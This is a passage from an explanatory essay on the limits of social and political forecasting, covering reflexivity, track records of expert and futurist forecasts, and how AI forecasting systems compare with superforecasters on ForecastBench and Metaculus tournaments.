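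Lorenz warns that the second kind can be difficult even in principle. A climate may stay in one state for so long that it looks permanent and then switch to another, as with ice ages, so even a long record may not show the full range of possible states. The record for modern societies is shorter, and eighty years of stability may not be enough to tell whether a country is stable by nature or between upheavals.

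### Forecasts that change their subject

Predictions about society can change what they predict, an effect called reflexivity. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, whereas a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A prediction can also make itself false. Merton had earlier argued that Karl Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers helped to inspire the labour movement, which then reduced that misery.

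A public forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the response. Suppose that a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and that the true probability is then 0.1 + 0.6p. The only accurate forecast solves

p = 0.1 + 0.6p

which gives p = 0.25. The newspaper does not even need to know the equation. If it publishes 10%, the true probability becomes 16%. If it publishes 16% next time, the true probability becomes 19.6%, and continued revision brings the forecast closer and closer to 25%.

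But suppose depositors are more nervous and the true probability is 0.1 + 1.5p, up to a maximum of 1. Starting from 10%, the same revisions lead to 25%, 47.5%, 81% and then 100%. The only accurate public forecast is now 100%, even though the bank would have had a 90% chance of surviving if the newspaper had published 0%.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists under fairly general conditions, as long as people's response to it has no sudden jumps. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues applied a similar idea to machine learning models that change the data they later learn from. For example, a lender's forecast of default can raise a borrower's interest rate and so make default more likely. They proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's response is weak enough relative to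 the way the model's errors are penalised. In the bank example, the response is weak enough when the number that multiplies p is below 1.

A stable model makes the best predictions for the world it has helped to create, but a different model might have produced a better and more predictable world. An agent with a large audience can use this by choosing which forecast to make true. For such an agent, reflexivity makes some events more predictable, and understanding how people will respond may help more than measuring the present precisely. The effect is much weaker for an agent that keeps its forecasts secret and has little influence.

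### Rivals that learn and rules that change

Unlike the weather, markets can change when people find ways to predict them. AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" because people look for patterns and, by acting on them, remove them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 signals that researchers had found to predict share returns. Profits from using the signals were 26% lower after the researchers' data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first fall suggests that some of the patterns were partly luck, and much of the further fall probably came from investors who had learned of the signals.

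Markets are hard for everyone to predict, even a very intelligent trader, because traders adapt to the patterns they find. Whoever finds a pattern first still earns the most from it. Weather does not adapt to forecasts, so predicting one storm correctly does not make the next one harder to predict.

Forty years of data can train a good weather model because the physical laws behind the weather have not changed in that time, but social data go out of date. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, may break down when a government tries to exploit them, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Laws, technologies and alliances also change for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

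The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper applied this argument to calculating machines as well as to people. He still accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

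Popper's argument is weaker against a forecaster far ahead of everyone else. He reasons that no predictor can work out its own future results before it reaches them. An AI that had already made a discovery could predict roughly when human scientists would make it too, but it still could not predict its own later discoveries. If those came quickly and changed society, the future would become less predictable for the AI as well as for people. A forecaster can also foresee that a discovery is likely without knowing its content, as engineers do when they expect better batteries within ten years.

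### How literal the chaos is

Some of society's unpredictability comes from literal chaos, because weather affects human events. In June 1944 Allied commanders postponed the invasion of Normandy by a day because of a storm. No one could have foreseen that delay a year earlier, however well they understood the war.

Small disturbances spread even further through births. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Almost any disturbance that changes people's daily schedules will therefore affect who is born, and within a century it could affect who leads every country. Predicting the names of leaders a hundred years ahead is therefore hopeless. Parfit's point doesn't settle whether different leaders would have produced a very different economy or balance of power, which is the question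 that matters for long-range planning.

Calling a whole society "chaotic" is mostly an analogy. Strictly, a chaotic system has fixed rules and a definite set of quantities that describe its state, and a society has neither for long. Nobody has a credible estimate of how long errors in forecasting a society take to double. Heninger and Johnson's argument requires proof that the system is chaotic, and no one has proved this for a society. The figures for weather, such as a hundredfold increase in computing for each extra day of forecast, therefore cannot be applied to politics.

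The lack of a proof does not make societies easy to predict. Shocks, thresholds, reflexivity and rivals can defeat a forecast as thoroughly as chaos can, but they reward different abilities:

| What makes the future uncertain | What would improve a forecast |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth of small errors | More precise knowledge of the present, with logarithmic returns |
| Errors that grow faster at smaller scales | Past a fixed limit, only a change to predicting averages |
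| A stream of new shocks | Early signs of the shocks |
| Thresholds, as in riots and close elections | Knowledge of the few people or votes near the threshold |
| Responses to the forecast itself | Knowledge of how people will respond |
| Rivals that adapt | Finding patterns before the rivals do |

Only the first two rows have returns that can be calculated in advance. For the others, the returns depend on how much relevant information exists before the event and how much of it people already use. An AI that could read millions of private messages might find the people near a threshold long before any pollster did. But it would gain nothing from those messages in an election that depended on a ballot paper nobody had yet designed.

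## How accurate people's forecasts have been over months, years and decades

Nobody can calculate how far ahead a society is predictable, so the evidence has to come from the track records of people's forecasts. A failed forecast alone does not show that the event was unpredictable. If the event depended on something too small for anyone to notice, a far more intelligent forecaster would have missed it too. But forecasters also fail because they lack data that somebody could have collected, have reasons not to say what they think, or reason badly, and an AI might do better on all three.

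### Forecasts that nobody can score

Luke Muehlhauser, working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, searched for old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but he could learn little from them (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use by 1988. Few came with probabilities, so he usually could not tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. There was also rarely a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, which made it hard to tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

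Even precise forecasts can be scored oddly. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of several hundred forecasts, including one from 1978 that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%. The scorers marked the forecast wrong because they treated it as a prediction of when the share would first reach 55%, which had happened in 1985.

Muehlhauser knew of no large and varied set of long-range forecasts without such problems. He thought two projects led by Philip Tetlock came closest, although both mostly tested forecasts over much shorter periods.

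### From a few months to five years

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics. They gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same as a share of its budget. Each specialist answered questions about two countries inside their field and two outside it.

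Muehlhauser compares forecasts for one or two years ahead with forecasts for mostly three to five years ahead. On Tetlock's scale, experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter horizon and 13% at the longer one. For people forecasting outside their field, the figures were 14% and 13%. At both horizons, stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points.

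Tetlock later wrote that experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out. That is true, but the experts were already poor at forecasting a year or two ahead, so the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed from Tetlock's statement.

The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's entry in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, found people who did much better, the superforecasters, and put them in teams. But most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives the tournament's range as a few weeks to several months. The project is therefore strong evidence about skill in short-range forecasting but weak evidence about anything longer.

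AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts by 25 to 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. Some of this margin may have come from a better method of combining forecasts rather than from better forecasters. Either way, the comparison suggests that the analysts' forecasts could have been a lot more accurate.

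The project's last annual report gives a hint about longer horizons. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% about half the time. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser says this is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but he doesn't claim it shows one.

### Bombs and borders

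Tetlock also asked a few people for forecasts that would take 25 years to score, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would secede.

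The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline forecast gives every case a probability equal to how often such changes actually occurred. No one could have known those frequencies in advance, so the baseline is fairly hard to beat.

| Topic and horizon | Cases in which change occurred | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
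| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons still had half the baseline's error at 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the changes that happened within that time and a 9% chance to those that did not. On borders, specialists were no more accurate than non-specialists over any period. Both groups had a third less error than the baseline at five years, but only about an eighth less at 25. The border forecasts were therefore approaching their prediction horizon at 25 years, while the nuclear forecasts were still well short of theirs.

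The specialists' forecasts depended more on knowing which questions to ask than on elaborate calculations, which may be why their advantage lasted so long. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that asking a few questions would reproduce most of such a forecast, including whether the country has a weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether other countries can reassure or pressure it.

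The study also found signs that some of the forecasting error could be reduced. Averaging several people's forecasts made them more accurate, and the gain was largest for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging adds no information, but it cancels out random differences in how people turn similar knowledge into a number. A careful individual could in principle avoid this random error without averaging.

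These results come from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The study therefore shows that people can sometimes forecast politics decades ahead, but not how many subjects are like nuclear weapons and how many are like borders.

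The forecasts could also be scored against only one course of history. The nuclear specialists had put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, against 13% for the others, and scored better because no war came. They would have scored worse if a war had broken out by 2007, and nobody can tell from the outcome which estimate was closer to the real risk.

### Why distant questions can look easier

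On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record their forecasts, long-range forecasts have scored better than short-range ones. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports an average Brier score of 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead.

The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Many of these concern dramatic events that probably won't happen, and a forecaster can score well by saying so. Suppose people ask who will win next month's close election and whether a major country will abolish money within ten years. The forecast about money will get the better score, even though the election would have been harder to call ten years earlier. To measure how accuracy changes with time, a researcher has to compare forecasts of the same event made at different times before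 it.

Selection can also make people look worse at forecasting than they are. Tournament organisers leave out questions with obvious answers, such as whether France and Germany will go to war next year, so forecasters get no credit for getting them right. Forecasts that little will change attract attention only when they are wrong, so people remember the failures. Selection can also make a forecaster look better than they are, if they become famous for one lucky success. Muehlhauser complains that both sides of the argument about long-range forecasting rely on lists of such anecdotes.

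The choice of questions also affects how to read *Expert Political Judgment*. Its experts struggled to beat people from other fields and simple extrapolation, on questions that the researchers had chosen to be uncertain. The columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, sums up the result as specialists being "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular version of the result, that the experts did no better than chance. Since nobody can list every possible question about the future, they propose that optimists and sceptics take turns nominating questions they expect the other side to get wrong.

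### Recessions

Recession forecasts avoid much of this problem, because economists forecast growth every year whether or not anything interesting is likely to happen. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined the average private-sector forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the country-years studied, about 12%. In April of the year before, forecasters had expected a fall in only 5 of the 153. By April of the recession year, they expected a fall in 84 of them, and by October in 118.

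The International Monetary Fund did almost exactly as badly. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a separate count by the economist Brigden, who found that since 1988 the Fund had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

Economists miss recessions partly because they usually publish a single growth figure, which is roughly an average over the possibilities. If an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, the average is growth of 1.2%. The published figure then shows no recession, even though the economist considers one quite likely. Counting missed recessions therefore makes forecasters look worse than they are, and judging the probabilities they assign would be a fairer test.

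But economists could also make more accurate forecasts with the information they already have. If a forecast makes full use of the available information, nobody can predict which way the forecaster will revise it next. An and colleagues found that when forecasters had revised their forecast of a country's growth by one percentage point between October and April, they tended to revise it by a further third of a point in the same direction by the following October. Anyone who noticed this could have improved the forecasts by making each revision larger. The researchers could not detect this pattern in recession years, when forecasters revised quickly but still too late.

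An and colleagues consider three explanations for why forecasters miss recessions, without choosing between them. Forecasters may lack the information or models to see a recession coming, a false prediction of recession may hurt their reputation more than a correct one would help it, or they may be slow to accept news that conflicts with their expectations. Fear of giving bad news can't be the whole explanation, because economists underestimate booms as well. They do pay attention to the data. According to VoxEU, they revise their forecasts for recession years every month, but by too little.

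### Wars

Rare events pose a similar difficulty for models of civil war. Jack Goldstone and colleagues' *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) used only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Two years ahead, the model correctly classified more than 80% of both the countries that became unstable and those that did not.

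Most of the model's warnings would still be false, because few countries become unstable. Suppose that 3 of 160 countries will, and that the model correctly classifies about 80% of those and 80% of the stable ones. It will flag two or three of the countries in danger and about 31 that will stay stable, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be false. A government could use such a list to decide where to send diplomats, but not to count on a war in a particular country.

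Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke tested a leading statistical model of civil war in *The Perils of Policy by P-value* (2010). The model never gave more than a 50% chance to any of the 107 outbreaks it was supposed to explain. Its factors were associated with war, but they changed too slowly to distinguish the year in which fighting began from the peaceful years before it.

Continuing violence is easier to forecast than new violence. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh found in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022) that a country's recent history of fighting is a good guide to whether it will see more. That history is useless for countries that have been at peace for years, but patterns in millions of newspaper articles gave some warning that the standard statistics missed.

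Secret information can matter even more. In the months before February 2022, the American and British governments warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, while French and German officials doubted it. The Americans had better intelligence about Russian plans, but they also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Knowing one leader's intentions did not help them predict how millions of Ukrainians would respond.

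### Two famous surprises

Hardly any specialist in 1985 expected the Soviet Union to be gone by the end of 1991. Poor reasoning was part of the cause. In the 1961 edition of the leading American economics textbook, Paul Samuelson suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984. In the 1980 edition he moved the date to 2002 at the earliest, although the failure of his first projection was a reason to doubt the method. Incentives may have contributed too, since an intelligence agency risks more by underrating an enemy than by overrating it.

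Missing data mattered at least as much. The Soviet government concealed many statistics and stopped publishing infant mortality figures in the 1970s, after they began to rise. Ordinary people also concealed their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that many citizens of communist countries pretended to support governments they disliked because everyone around them seemed to support those governments. Once a few people protested safely, others learned how many agreed with them and joined in, much as in Granovetter's crowd of potential rioters. In a survey of East Germans taken four months after the Berlin Wall opened, 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them, and only 5% said they had expected it.

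The timing also depended on small events. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power because three elderly leaders died in 28 months, and a different successor might have sent troops into Eastern Europe in 1989. In August 1991, hardliners detained Gorbachev but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance.

A better forecaster with honest statistics and a reliable survey of private opinion could have seen by 1980 that the Soviet Union was fragile. The dissident Andrei Amalrik concluded this in 1970 without such data, though he expected a war with China to bring about the collapse by the mid-1980s. No one could have worked out so far ahead what year the Soviet Union would collapse, or how. By April 1991, when the uncertainty had narrowed to months, the CIA was warning of economic breakdown and a possible move by the hardliners.

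Economists' failure to forecast the damage from the 2008 financial crisis looks less like a result of chaos, because they were partly wrong about the present. In January 2008, they expected on average that the American economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by 2.8%. By the official dating, a recession had already begun in December 2007, but the committee that sets the dates did not announce this until a year later.

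The banks' own analysts knew that a fall in house prices would cause large losses on risky mortgages, but they considered such a fall very unlikely. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2005 report by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They estimated that if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, a typical pool of risky mortgages would lose about 17% of its value. They called this scenario a "meltdown" and gave it a 5% chance. Prices across the country eventually fell by about 27%, the first national fall on that scale since the 1930s.

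Incentives made forecasts of the 2008 financial crisis worse. Banks paid the agencies that rated the mortgage investments they sold, and fund managers who left the market too early lost clients. Regulators also could not see how much the large institutions owed one another. Small events had their largest effect in September 2008, when a rescue of Lehman Brothers fell through over a weekend and the crisis became far more severe. Sensitivity to such events could explain why nobody foresaw how bad that autumn would be, but not why so few people foresaw trouble in a housing market where prices had risen much faster than incomes for years. An AI with access to the banks' accounts might have done far better.

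### Slow trends and old futurists

Population forecasts have a much better record. Muehlhauser lists a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was only 4% too high, and the United Nations had come about as close in 1958. But world population was growing by roughly 1.8% a year in the late 1970s, and applying that rate to the 1975 population of 4.1 billion gives 6.4 billion for 2000. Skill therefore added almost nothing to the forecast, and a superintelligence could have removed at most the remaining 4% error.

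Another 1972 forecast on Muehlhauser's list was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would be at 380 parts per million in 2000. It reached about 370. The forecast level was less than 3% too high, but the forecast increase since 1972 was too high by about a quarter. Long-range forecasts of slow trends often look more accurate than they are, because most of the final figure was already there at the start.

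Some technological trends have been regular enough to extrapolate for decades, and futurists have tried to predict what the resulting technology would do. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky considers predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made at least 30 years ahead, and often more than 50. About half of Asimov's came true, including some that were far from obvious. A similar share of Clarke's came true, though these were less impressive, as did about 35% of Heinlein's. Karnofsky finds this encouraging, since the writers put much less work into their predictions than people now put into forecasts about AI.

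The programmer Dan Luu assessed the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia whose predictions were old enough to check. Luu concludes that their record is quite bad and treats this as evidence against current efforts to plan for the distant future.

The two disagree partly because they chose different people and partly because scoring requires judgment about what counts as correct. For example, the scorers marked Heinlein wrong for claiming in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. One reader of Karnofsky objected to this, but the scorers may have thought Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers. The percentages also have no baseline. Being right half the time is remarkable if each prediction had one chance in twenty of coming true, but poor if a well-read person of the time would have agreed with most of them.

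What futurists get wrong may matter more than how often they are wrong. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression based on many old predictions, not a count. Futurists seemed good at judging what would become technically possible, but they were often too optimistic about when, and they showed little ability to foresee the social consequences.

### Forecasts of AI

Recent forecasts of AI are useful here because many people gave exact numbers in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of them working in AI, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

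| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents predicted most test scores more accurately than AI's effects in the world. They underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern, so they were not consistently too excited or too cautious.

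*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

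Todd made the same mistake. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his errors. After progress sped up in 2024, he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also overlooked that on a steady curve of this kind, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. Both were errors in reasoning about public data, and superforecasters made similar ones in this unfamiliar field despite their strong record in geopolitics.

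In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) argues that people have forecast AI successfully mainly by extending technical trends, and that this success will not carry over to politics. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that shifted people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological versions. He now says he was largely wrong about the propaganda and probably wrong about the persuasion. In a later scenario, *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors have been roughly right about technology, but they expected China to merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, which did not happen.

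Two scenarios with the same lead author are a small sample, and Nardo's division does not fit every case. Forecasters missed revenue by half, even though it is an economic result with a steep and regular trend. Most of them also made a correct social forecast, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total output, though this was easy for anyone who expected little to change.

Still, the contrast fits the older evidence on weapons and borders. Progress on tests follows a curve that anyone can extend, and the main skill is believing that the curve will continue. Nardo's list of the questions that now matter includes whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, and who most influences President Trump's views on it. Neither question has a curve to extend. A good forecaster would need to know what a few people privately want and how each will respond to the others,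 and some of those people have not yet decided.

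## Whether AI forecasters surpass the best people

AI systems now compete with people in forecasting tournaments on unresolved questions about politics, business and science. These tournaments are the most direct test of headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. If AI systems became much more accurate than the best people with the same public information, that would show that some human error was reducible. Human accuracy might be close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, if the systems stopped improving at about that level. By late 2026, the best systems had become about as accurate as the best people on questions about the next few months.

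### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads them through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) outlines how the leading system, made by the company Cassi AI, works:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
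2. It retrieves recent material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and settles on a final probability.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked a similar system, from the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources. Its explanation was that several unlikely things all had to happen, including a remedy for more than 200 viruses, approval and mass production within 14 years, and wide use against a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, and their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy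 because all three may have relied on the same published facts.

The main advantage of AI forecasters is how much research they can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville still thinks AI generally has worse judgment than people, because it lacks what they learn from experience. But he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, since people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do. If he is right, some human forecasting error comes from a lack of time, and a faster forecaster can avoid it.

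### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from data series, such as share prices or records of armed conflict, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. ForecastBench adjusts each forecaster's average Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it into an index:

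index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In October 2026, Harford reported that superforecasters scored 68.9 on a forecasting index and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. Someone who always answers 50% scores 50 on this index, and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that did not would also score 68.9, which is still far from perfect foresight.

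In July the institute concluded that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These gaps are too small to show that the superforecasters were more accurate, but that does not establish parity.

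AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on the data questions, which suit a machine because much of the work is looking up how often something has happened before. The institute gave more weight to the market questions, which more often concern unusual events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on those too.

### A two-year-old baseline and a visible price

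Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update them. AI systems answer new questions every round, so ForecastBench has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw. The institute agrees that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

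The human score includes some of the benefit of teamwork, because it is based on the median of the superforecasters' predictions, and combining predictions cancels some individual errors. But the superforecasters could not argue with one another or revise their predictions as news came in. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026 but had reported no results by early December.

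Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives every forecaster, human or AI, the price of each market question ten days before the forecast is due. The institute had found that the predictions of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates how well copying would work. On market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, and Cassi's is −0.0220. Converted to the index, the August scores on market questions were:

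| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own language models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who submits the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Someone who submits the price on the day the forecast is due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The basic language models' forecasts added little information to the market price, and the models would have done better by copying the price exactly. Copying cannot explain Cassi's score, even if its system looked up a later price, but luck might. Dominus tested 527 entries against the displayed price and found that 442 did reliably worse. None did reliably better after allowing for the number of tests.

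Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Each would pass an ordinary statistical test if considered alone, and Dominus argues that they should be considered separately because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute singled out Cassi because it led the same leaderboard, which makes it more likely that Cassi had been lucky.

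On 57 market questions, the superforecasters' error was about 17% smaller than the market's. This is some evidence that a skilled forecaster can improve on a market price, but 57 questions are too few to show by how much.

The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently done better. For example, they gave the September 2025 cut a 100% chance beforehand, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. This advantage is very small, since a 92% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a perfect forecast. The Federal Reserve also has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so this comparison provides little evidence.

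### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by recruiting people each season to answer the same questions as AI systems, in tournaments called FutureEval. In spring 2026, ten professionals with excellent records answered 99 questions, such as what petrol would cost in April and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems, known as bots, could not see the professionals' forecasts.

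Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. This is close to the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, because the people work as a team.

For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means that the bots gave the truth less weight. The last column of the table converts each season's average into a single example. If the professionals gave 60% to what happened, it shows what the bots would have given.

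| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly caught up with the professionals. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin", but by September *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) had reported the spring result.

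The professionals' lead in summer 2026 is far too small to be statistically significant. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, estimates a 93.5% chance that equally good teams would differ by at least this much. The teams may still differ in skill, because the same figure implies that either could really be ahead by about six points. In the individual rankings, people took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

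Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals. Combining forecasts cancels errors only when the errors differ, and the weaker bots added new ones.

### Luck in the Cup and money in the markets

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026 people finished first and second, and a Preseen bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier given a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Economist's September report on the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people.

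Cup results are weaker evidence than FutureEval because luck plays a large part. More than a thousand people entered in spring, and in a field that size some moderately good forecasters will get lucky on most of fifty questions. When Alexander checked the rankings partway through the summer cup, only two of the people from the spring top ten were still there. Two of the leading bots had also stayed in the top ten, but another, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to 40th.

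Reports of trading profits are even harder to interpret. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A person might need hours to find and study one mispriced market, and could bet only a few thousand dollars before the price moved. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week, so the profit may come more from speed than from better accuracy. The founder did not expect to repeat it, because most of the easy profits were gone and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

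AI may have its clearest advantage in finance, where data are plentiful and results arrive quickly. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared company earnings forecasts by the start-up Samaya with Wall Street's estimates. Samaya's forecasts were more accurate in 40 of 50 cases. If the two were equally accurate and the cases independent, the chance of a result at least that good would be about 1 in 84,000.

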